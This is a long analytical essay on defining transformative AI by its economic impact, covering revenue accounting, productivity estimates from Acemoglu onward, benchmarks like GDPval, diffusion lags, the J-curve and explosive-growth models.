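Most of these revenue figures are "run rates", which a company calculates by scaling up its revenue from a quarter, a month or even a day to a full year. Forlini calls this an informal measure and notes that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its own. According to Landymore, OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with projected customer use of its products. Anthropic published audited-style detail only when it prepared to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI is still private, so outsiders depend on leaks.

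A company can cross a revenue threshold because of its accounting method, without any change in its business. In September 2026 many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. In October Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave the figure as $50 billion. The gap came from how sales through cloud providers were counted. When a customer pays a provider $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain such sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted a fair comparison. Both methods comply with US accounting standards, so a question with a threshold of $60 billion would have to specify which one to use.

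Even perfect accounts would be a poor measure of benefit, because competition passes gains on to users. If a tool saves a firm $1,000 a month and costs $50 to run, a sole supplier might charge $900. If several rivals offer equally good tools, the price may fall close to $50. The benefit to the economy is still $950, but revenue has fallen by about 94 percent. Nadella expects something like this on a large scale, with the biggest gains going to the industries that use AI. Competition also makes any single company a poor gauge. OpenAI's flat autumn coincided with a well-received Google model and Amazon's first open model, and some of the spending that OpenAI lost may have gone elsewhere.

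In a boom, revenue can overstate AI's economic impact. Firms may buy AI because their competitors have, before they know whether it helps, and those purchases still count in full. AI companies also buy heavily from one another. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 records $24.1 billion from OpenAI (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*), and around 70% of Microsoft's AI business reportedly depends on OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). If a user pays OpenAI $100 and OpenAI pays Microsoft $60 of it for computing, the two companies' AI revenues add up to $160, although the user spent only $100. When OpenAI pays its suppliers with investors' money, the suppliers' revenue may not come from users' spending.

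Anthropic's spending commitments illustrate how much depends on future demand. Associated Press reports that the company has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. As Anthropic spends the money, its suppliers will record it as AI revenue, whether or not Anthropic's customers ever want that much computing.

### Why judge by impact

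Nadella favored a growth benchmark on the grounds that AI companies cannot fake it. He dismissed a company's announcement that it had reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". A lab can train a model on questions like those in a test and choose which results to publish. It cannot produce 10 percent growth in the world economy unless a vast number of buyers find the product worth paying for, and government statisticians, not the lab, measure that growth. This protection is strongest for growth and weakest for revenue, where the company being judged reports its own figures.

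Nadella also had an interest in a benchmark that would take many years to reach, because at the time of the interview Microsoft still stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. His point about gaming is valid despite that interest.

Impact definitions also avoid most of the choices that make a capability definition hard to write. Nobody has to set a cost limit or a success rate in advance, because a hospital that finds an AI system too expensive or too error-prone will stop paying for it. Nobody has to guess which abilities will matter, either. If modest systems transform the economy through a use that no benchmark covers, the change will still appear in economic output.

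Most people care about AI because it may affect their incomes and jobs, and they have little reason to care about a test score that changes neither. In the interview, Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion, so 10 percent growth would add $10 trillion a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at well over $100 billion a year, is still only about 1 percent of that.

Definitions based on economic impact can't be applied until the impact appears, and they are less useful for some kinds of research. In September 2025 the three economists behind the TFP threshold held a conference on transformative AI. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the organizers asked participants to assume a technology described by ability, a "country of geniuses in a data center", and work out its effects on the economy. They could hardly have used their own threshold for this, because if faster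 productivity growth is part of the definition, nobody can ask whether transformative AI would cause it.

Growth also measures only one kind of impact. Karnofsky's 2016 list included surveillance and autonomous weapons, which could change who holds power without making anyone richer. If a government used AI to make its rule permanent, or a war fought with AI weapons destroyed several large economies, the world would change enormously, but growth would be further from a threshold of 10 or 30 percent than before.

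## Work that AI could do and work it is doing

Under a potential-impact definition, AI is transformative once it would have a stated economic effect if people used it wherever it was profitable. This avoids the long wait for the effect to appear in growth figures and, unlike a benchmark score, specifies how large the economic effect must be. But someone has to judge what would happen if AI were used much more widely than it is.

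### Three potential-impact definitions

Cotra's growth threshold is of this kind, because it assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable. She therefore forecasts when the software will exist, and world growth could still be 3 percent that year. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Cotra described a simpler proxy, the computation needed to train a single model that would cause the transition if many copies were deployed everywhere. The two conditions differ slightly, because a model that costs more to run than the people it replaces might cause the transition if it were used everywhere, but not if it were used only where it was profitable.

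Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks that it "can readily perform". In the report's sense, AI can readily perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and change their workflows so that AI could do the task in practice, and could finish this within one year if they made it a priority. For example, if AI could handle a hospital's billing only after the hospital had spent three years reorganising its records, it could not readily do the billing, even if it did well in a demonstration with tidy records.

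Davidson weights each task by the total amount people earned doing it in 2020, which fixes the list of tasks in the same way as Karnofsky's 2016 wording. He also distinguishes performing a task from fully automating it, which requires being able to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing the task. If AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but there were only enough chips to run one copy, it could automate almost none of them.

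His main starting point was AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks. In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, he put world output at about $100 trillion a year and labour's share at about half, so AI at this level could add roughly $10 trillion a year. His median guess was that AI would take three more years to be able to readily automate all cognitive tasks. He expected actual use to take longer, about ten years to go from 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent, if people kept the AI's goals in line with their own.

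The Future Fund, a grantmaker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used a third definition in 2022, when it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its mind about AI. Beckstead, who announced the contest, asked readers to imagine a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. Artificial general intelligence would count as developed if AI systems "power a comparably profound transformation" to the one that would follow in such a world. The imagined world sets only how large the change must be. Read literally, "power" means that the change has to happen, which would make this an impact definition. "Could power" would have made it a potential-impact definition, and some entrants may have read it that way because the contest asked when AGI would be "developed".

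The judges were to assess whether essays moved the fund's probabilities, but the fund collapsed with FTX before it could pay out, so nobody had to settle the point. A smaller successor contest at Open Philanthropy dropped the transformation from its working definition. It described AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.

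### Who could settle it

No statistical agency records what AI would do if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson says that most of his quantities are not straightforward to measure, at least for now. To estimate the starting level, he used published figures for the size of the AI market, which were then between $10 billion and $100 billion a year. Automating 1 percent of cognitive tasks should add about $500 billion, so he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent. By the same arithmetic, the $105 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by August 2026 corresponds to about 0.2 percent. But this method uses what firms are buying to estimate what AI could do, and a potential-impact definition is useful only because the two can differ.

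A judge could test Davidson's share more directly by drawing 200 tasks at random from the 2020 list, giving better-paid tasks a higher chance of selection, and paying teams to try to automate each one within a year. If 40 attempts succeeded at a profit, the estimate would be 20 percent, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The test would be expensive, but people on both sides could check the result.

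The same trial could not settle whether AI meets Cotra's definition. It would show that a firm can profit from automating one task at today's wages and prices, but Cotra's condition involves every firm doing so at once, which would change wages, prices and the demand for computer chips. Judging this would require an economic model, and economists using nearly the same model have reached answers that differ by a factor of ten or more.

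### From exposure to adoption

A task passes through several stages before AI is doing it in the economy. The numbers below are invented, and start from 100 hours of work:

- **Exposed.** AI could substantially reduce the time the task takes, judging by a description of it. Say this is true of 60 hours.
- **Done well enough.** AI produces work that the customer or employer would accept. If 70 percent of the exposed work passes, 42 hours remain.
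- **Cheaper than a worker.** The saving covers the computing, the set-up and the checking. If half passes, 21 hours remain.
- **Permitted.** Law, contracts and professional rules allow it. If 80 percent passes, about 17 hours remain.
- **Adopted.** Somebody has actually made the change. If 30 percent passes, AI is doing 5 of the original 100 hours.

Technically feasible automation is the 21 hours left after the cost stage, and deployed automation is the 5 hours at the end. A report that AI affects 60 percent of work and a report that it does 5 percent could both be true. Because the pass rates multiply, raising each by a fifth would increase deployed automation from 5 hours to about 12.5.

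Exposure is the loosest of these measures. The best-known estimate, by Eloundou and colleagues, includes tasks that AI would only speed up as well as those it could take over. Permission is harder to classify. A law-abiding firm can't profit from a use that is banned, so a strict reading of Cotra's proviso would let a ban delay transformative AI even if the software stayed the same. Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to specify that the imagined world has no such bans.

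### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known attempt to put numbers on part of this chain is by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in total factor productivity is roughly the share of the economy that those tasks make up, multiplied by the average cost saving in them. Acemoglu breaks this into four numbers:

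TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

Of every $100 of output, $19.90 comes from tasks exposed to AI. Using AI will be profitable within ten years in 23 percent of those tasks, which leaves $4.58. Labour makes up 57 percent of the cost of that work, or $2.61, and AI saves 27 percent of that, or about 70 cents. Total factor productivity (TFP) therefore ends the decade about 0.7 percent higher than it would have been without AI. That adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, too little to notice in the official figures.

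Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on the profitable share, which came from a study of computer vision, the part of AI that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that US firms would find it worthwhile to use AI in 23 percent of vision tasks at the costs of the time. Acemoglu applied that figure to AI in general and to a whole decade.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed three of the inputs. They raised the exposed share to 60 percent, citing a study that looked at the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. They raised the profitable share to around 50 percent, the level Svanberg and colleagues' projections give within ten years if the computing costs of AI keep falling by about 22 percent a year. They put the cost saving at 40 percent by including a study of programmers that Acemoglu had left out because he thought it tested too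 narrow a task. The product is 6.8 percent over the decade, or 0.68 percentage points a year.

The change in exposure has the largest effect, tripling the result, while the change in profitability roughly doubles it and the change in savings raises it by about half. It is also perhaps the least well supported of the three, because the 60 percent is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that this is similar to the share of GDP the formula requires. Their lowest and highest plausible values for each input give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, which puts Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom of their range.

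Later studies have mostly raised the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* finds that 40 percent of US labour income is potentially exposed to generative AI, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured the gain per task in an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some worked without AI and others with one of thirteen models. Those with AI earned 81 percent more per minute at a fixed rate per task, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8 percent.

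The same paper puts these results into Acemoglu's formula and gets a gain of about 20 percent over ten years. It assumes that using AI is profitable in every exposed task, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages, and projects an average productivity increase of 175 percent in those tasks. But the formula uses cost savings, which cannot exceed 100 percent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much in an hour costs 64 percent less per unit of output. With that figure, the gain falls to about 7 percent. Using the productivity gain in place of the cost saving matters little when effects are small, since a 14 percent productivity gain is a 12 percent saving, but here it nearly triples the result.

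| Estimate | Exposed share | Profitable share | Labour cost saving | Labour's share of costs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, as published | 19.9% | 100% | 175% (a productivity gain) | 57% | 19.9% |
| The same, with the gain converted to a saving | 19.9% | 100% | 64% | 57% | 7.2% |

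The assumption that using AI is always profitable is also optimistic. Running the model may be cheap, but a firm has to connect it to its own systems and pay someone to check the results. A more cautious update would combine Penn Wharton's exposure of 40 percent, Aghion and Bunel's profitable share of 50 percent, and the 45 percent saving implied by the measured 81 percent gain. That gives about 5 percent over the decade, seven times Acemoglu's figure. This estimate still uses office tasks lasting 20 to 60 minutes to represent all exposed work.

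*AI Economics* (2026) describes another version, which applies the same formula to data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude and finds 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. None of these estimates would clearly meet Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold, which requires at least 2 extra points a year if TFP normally grows by 1 percent. However, the formula covers only savings on existing tasks. Aghion and Bunel point out that it omits any help AI gives in producing new ideas, and the more extreme forecasts depend mainly on that help.

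### Measuring what AI could do

Two benchmarks from 2025 use jobs that people had been paid to do to estimate what work AI could do. OpenAI's GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or producing an engineering drawing. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported a figure of about 71 percent for its newer GPT-5.2.

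The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human freelancers had spent an average of about 29 hours on each project. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and in October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

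Models have improved much since then, so those scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. But the first results from the two studies came out within weeks of each other, and one was nearly twenty times the other. GDPval tasks come with background material and require one well-defined product, while a freelance project may involve many files and steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the project. The two also cover different kinds of work, and both measure quality more than cost. Someone using them to estimate the share of work AI could do would have to decide whether an employer needs a good draft or a finished project.

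Results also depend on whether a test measures AI alone or a person using it. In the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, expert graders scored self-contained tasks from 0 to 7. People without AI averaged 3.5 and people with AI about 4.3, and giving them a stronger model did not raise their average. The strongest models working alone scored from 5 to 6 or more, so users' edits had apparently made the work worse. A firm that gave its staff the best model but left the final version to them would have lost much of the quality the model could have supplied.

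### Measuring what AI is doing

Usage data come closer to measuring deployment. The Anthropic Economic Index matches samples of conversations with Claude to occupational tasks on a list kept by the US Department of Labor. Its first report, in February 2025, found that in about 36 percent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, and in about 4 percent, for at least three-quarters. This shows how widely people try AI across kinds of work, but a task can count even if most people in the occupation never use AI for it. The data also don't show whether Claude's answers were useful, and they exclude the use of competitors' models.

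The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks, asks firms directly whether they use AI. In mid-2025, about 9 percent said they had recently used it to produce goods or services. Because the survey counts firms, a two-person shop and a national bank have similar weight. A firm that drafts one advertisement with AI gives the same answer as one that has automated its whole call centre. The survey may also miss employees who use a chatbot without telling their manager.

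The two sources can therefore give very different impressions without contradicting each other. Neither measures the share of working hours that AI has taken over.

### The laboratories as a test case

The gap between the work AI could do and the work it is doing should be unusually small at AI companies, because most of the barriers that slow adoption elsewhere are weak there. These companies build the models, can use them before anyone else, and employ people who know how to get good work out of them. Regulators also have little say over whether their programmers use AI.

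The reported amount of automation depends heavily on what is measured. According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

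Both figures can be right, because writing code is only part of research. If it took up a quarter of researchers' time, AI that wrote 90 percent of the code would have taken over at most 23 percent of their work, and less after subtracting the time they spent instructing it and reviewing the results. The 26 percent figure is more relevant to a definition such as PASTA, but it is also more subjective. Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, and two raters could easily disagree about who "led" a project if a person contributed the idea and Claude did the rest.

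In October 2026, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. A forecaster could give the automated share as "most" or as about 12 percent, depending on whether a task counts as automated when AI does most of the work or only when no human has to help. The 88 percent figure also doesn't distinguish a change that needed one sentence of direction from one that an engineer largely rewrote.

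## Why adoption takes years or decades

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the best access to their own models and few rules limiting how they use them, yet people still direct most of the research there. Most organisations face more obstacles. The diffusion lag is the time between when a technology can do a task and when it is widely used for it. If AI could do most office work by 2030 and the lag were two years, a capability definition and an impact definition would give nearly the same date for transformative AI. If the lag were 30 years, a forecast of 2030 could be right under the capability definition and a forecast of 2060 could be right under the impact definition.

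### Redesigning the work

The standard example of a long lag is electric power in factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. New York and London had generating stations by the early 1880s. But around 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting.

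Factories were slow to benefit from electricity partly because their buildings were designed for steam. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine with several floors stacked around it, and belts drove all the machines at the same speed, according to the History News Network. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept the belts and the floors, and gained little. They gained more when they gave machines their own motors and arranged them in the order of the work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that factories also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people, and that owners learned what worked only by experiment. Electric motors passed half of factory power around 1920, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's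 paper. The full effect on productivity came about 40 years after the first power stations.

An insurer that drafts its letters with AI but still sends every claim through five departments is like the owner who kept the belts. The AI may save an hour on a claim that spends three weeks waiting in queues. To save the three weeks, the insurer would have to decide which departments it still needs.

David wrote his paper in response to a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David pointed out that the microprocessor was only about 20 years old in 1990, roughly as old as power stations were in 1900. The comparison shows that a large effect can follow a long delay, but not that it will, because plenty of inventions that had changed little after 20 years never changed much.

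### Skills, data and old equipment

Even people who have a tool and want to use it need time to get good at it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had removed most other obstacles. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team has accepted).

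Output hardly changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising, doubling after roughly nine months of use. The company as a whole came close to its target in the tenth month. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Better models came out during this period, and He and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of practice, so some of the apparent learning may be due to better tools. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case, and most firms would probably take longer.

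AI systems also need information that an organisation may not have in usable form, because much of what it knows is in its employees' heads. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers will have to adapt AI to each sector, and for complex tasks to each organisation, through trial and error. Privacy rules limit how far one hospital's experience can help another.

Existing equipment delays adoption even when the new kind is better. Suppose a factory's steam system costs $60,000 a year to run. An electric system would cost $40,000 a year to run plus $30,000 in loan payments, or $70,000 in all, so the owner will keep the steam engine until it wears out. Somebody building a new factory has to buy one system or the other. If steam equipment also costs $30,000 a year in loan payments, steam would cost $90,000 a year in all, and the new factory will choose electricity. The existing factory will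 adopt electricity years later, even though the technology is equally good in both cases.

Software ages in a similar way. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gains were largest in code repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones. That company's code dates back only to 2012, and most large banks and government agencies run on much older code.

### Liability and regulation

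In medicine, lending and criminal justice, mistakes can do serious harm, and someone has to take responsibility for them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a list of about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still relied on simple, decades-old formulas. More complex models are harder to understand, so they are harder to test for every situation in which they might be used.

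One of their examples is a tool from Epic, a health software company, that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and sent doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That information was in the historical records, but a doctor who has already prescribed the drugs doesn't need the warning.

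The example also shows how hard it is to tell a slow adopter from a weak product. Hospitals that refused to buy the tool would have looked slow to adopt, even though the tool did not work. Patel, who interviewed Nadella, suspects that people often blame slow diffusion when the real problem is that the AI lacks the necessary abilities.

Some rules would delay the adoption of even an excellent AI system. Medical researchers, for example, need to run trials on people. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *AGI is not a milestone*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that society should not let AI run large trials by itself. Under such a rule, AI could not replace the researcher, however good it was at designing experiments. Whether AI met a capability definition that covers "every task" would then depend on the law as well as the technology, unless the definition made an exception for legal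 limits.

### When the next step becomes the bottleneck

If AI speeds up one step of a process, work piles up at the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption were probably using AI privately.

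Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before. Their commits, the bundles of changes that developers save, rose by 180 percent. They worked on 50 percent more projects but put out only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that others can install. People still had to review the code, fit it together and decide when it was ready.

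Demirer and colleagues summarise this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more AI output is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. Suppose that code x and human effort h matter equally to that stage and both start at 1. Its output is then

((x⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, but an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 percent unless people also put in more effort or AI takes over some of their work.

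The gains for users were smaller still. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. New apps have arrived faster in three of them since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The data also leave out software that firms write for themselves, where AI might be helping more.

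Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe software development as three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that people will stand behind. They think AI has already compressed most of the middle layer and that better models won't do the same to the other two. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can delegate it, so people move on to decisions that still give them an advantage. Customers and the law also expect someone to be accountable for the result.

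A review of earlier studies found that coding took between 9 and 61 percent of developers' time. If coding took no time at all, developers at the low end could produce about 1.1 times as much as before, and those at the high end about 2.6 times as much.

Code review, which belongs to the delivery layer, has changed faster than their argument implies. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the order to double output, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviewers did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. The automated reviews may have been good enough, or the problems may take longer to surface. If the reviews were good enough, the bottleneck at this company was partly due to limits in AI's ability, and AI had begun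 to remove it.

A similar backlog could build up in science. If AI helps a chemist think of ten good experiments a week but the laboratory can run only three, the backlog grows by seven a week. The chemist still benefits from choosing the best three, but results won't arrive three times as fast until the laboratory can run more experiments.

### How long earlier technologies took

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. They arrived an average of 45 years after invention, with newer technologies arriving sooner. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

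| Technology | Year of invention in the data | Average lag across countries, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

On average, a technology invented a century after another had an adoption lag about two-thirds shorter. If AI followed the pattern of the internet, it would reach most countries within a few years.

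These numbers are hard to apply directly to AI for several reasons. They measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, which can come long before wide use. For 4G, Fink and colleagues counted everyone living within range of a signal, even people without a phone that could use it. Their data also end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years for a technology launched in 2009, and the slowest countries may be missing. The lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date electric vehicles from a 1973 General Motors prototype, and a later date would make the lag much shorter. For AI, the starting point could be the first neural networks in the 1950s or ChatGPT in 2022.

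Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling behind in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies in their data about half as intensively as advanced economies do. Whether AI meets a threshold for gross world product depends mostly on how intensively people use it, so shorter arrival lags are only weak evidence that it would do so quickly.

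### The productivity J-curve

While firms are reorganising, official statistics can make them look less efficient than they are. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) attributes this to assets that accountants don't record, such as trained staff, new procedures and well-organised data.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, or $10 million in total. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and instead reorganise the firm's records so that AI can use them. The firm now sells $9 million of goods a year with the same 100 workers, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But if the new records are worth what they cost, the firm is also producing $1 million of records each year, and its true output hasn't changed.

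In the third year the ten go back to production. The firm now has records worth $2 million, which bring in an extra $400,000 a year, and it sells $10.4 million of goods. Measured productivity jumps by nearly 16 percent that year. The firm's true efficiency did not change in this example. Measured productivity fell while the firm was building the records because they weren't counted as output. It rose once the firm was using them because they weren't counted as an input either. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, like a J.

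For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' formula for the amount by which official figures understate TFP growth comes to roughly

unrecorded investment per recorded dollar × recorded investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock).

Suppose firms spend 1 percent of output on AI equipment and build $2 of unrecorded assets for each dollar they spend. If this investment grows by 40 percent a year and the stock of capital by 15 percent, official figures understate growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by 2 × 1 percent × (0.40 − 0.15), or half a percentage point a year. When investment grows more slowly than the stock, the figures overstate TFP growth instead. A threshold for TFP growth could therefore be hard to reach in the early years of AI and too easy for a while afterwards.

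The effect seems to have been large for earlier computing. In the version of their paper published in 2021, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the unrecorded assets tied to computer hardware and software puts the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 15.9 percent above the official figure. They infer the size of these assets from share prices, reasoning that investors who value a firm at more than its recorded assets must be paying for something else. That may be unrecorded assets, but it may also be market power or excitement. The method would be especially hard to trust during an AI boom, because inflated share prices would look like a large stock of unrecorded assets.

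### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor combine many of these mechanisms into a general view of AI. They distinguish four things that people often confuse. Methods are advances such as large language models, and applications are products built on them, such as an AI code editor. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, and it may require new laws, habits and kinds of organisation. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce a sudden change in the economy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades.

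They therefore argue that AGI is not a milestone, and contrast it with the first nuclear weapon, which clearly worked and changed the world at once. They expect that if a company announced AGI, people would dispute whether the system qualified, and businesses would still have years of work to do before it changed much. They also argue that OpenAI's definition of AGI describes the state of the world rather than a property of a system, because whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends on how people have organised those jobs. On this view, nobody could be confident that AI could automate most jobs until it was already widely used in them.

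That last argument is a serious objection to potential-impact definitions, but it is slightly overstated. A trial in 50 hospitals would be good evidence of what AI could do in the other 5,000. A milestone can also be useful without causing immediate change. The first power stations did little for productivity in the 1880s, but someone who understood what they made possible could have forecast the next half-century better than someone who watched only factory output. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves plan to track ability thresholds that they regard as necessary, though not always sufficient, for large effects.

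### Why AI might spread faster

Suppliers had to ship electric motors to each factory, and workers had to install them. A new AI model can reach existing customers on the day of its release, through phones and computers they already own. More than a billion people now use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant delivery has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but argue that "deployment is not diffusion". About 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. That estimate is now more than two years old, and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August 2026, which suggests that serious use is growing much faster than the comparison with electricity implies.

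Unlike the dynamo, AI may also be able to do some of the work of its own adoption. A coding agent can rewrite an old program, connect two databases or turn a manager's notes into a training manual. If AI gets better at these tasks as its other abilities improve, the adoption lag will shrink, and average lags from the age of steam will be a poor guide. New firms can also start without old software or an old organizational structure, and take customers from firms that change too slowly.

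The evidence that AI can integrate itself is mixed so far. If it could already do this well, old code should be one of the first places to benefit, yet the gains in He and colleagues' study had barely reached it by April 2026. But automated review at the same company spread within months. Rewriting a program also doesn't settle which department should lose its veto over insurance claims, or who is liable when a claim goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such obstacles to remain even if AI learns to improve its own design, though they concede in a footnote to their guide that such self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

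## Whether full automation would speed up growth

Even if every firm used AI wherever it helped, world growth might not reach 20 to 30 percent a year. Growth would depend on how much of the economy's work AI could do, and on how badly people needed the work it couldn't do.

### The case for explosive growth

The argument that growth would explode begins with machines that can replace people in every kind of work. At present the two mostly complement each other, because a second excavator adds little without a second driver. Firms can build more excavators but not more drivers, so growth depends mainly on technology that makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek put the growth of such technology in developed countries at about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. If machines could do everything the drivers do, total output would be

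output = A × machines + B × workers,

and a shortage of workers would no longer limit it.

The argument also depends on machines building more machines. In this formula, A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose A is 0.5, owners reinvest half of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 20 percent a year. Output soon grows almost as fast, even if technology does not improve.

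Digital workers might multiply even faster, because running another copy of a model takes only more chips and electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that enough computing to match one human brain cost about $15,000. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest. At $15,000, the saving rate must be at least 20 percent, which is in line with past rates in Western countries. But the estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out the cost of a body. If robot bodies added $50,000 to the average cost, the required saving rate would be about 56 percent.

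Growth would keep accelerating only if people kept reinvesting their new wealth instead of spending it. Trammell and Korinek find that, under standard assumptions about preferences, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, because owners earn a higher return on better machines.

Faster research would push growth up further. A new design can serve every factory at once, so an economy that doubles both its machines and its research should more than double its output. Ideas get harder to find, and Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by only about 25 percent. Even at that rate, doubling both machines and research would multiply output by about 2.5. The larger economy could then build more machines and do more research, and the growth rate would keep rising.

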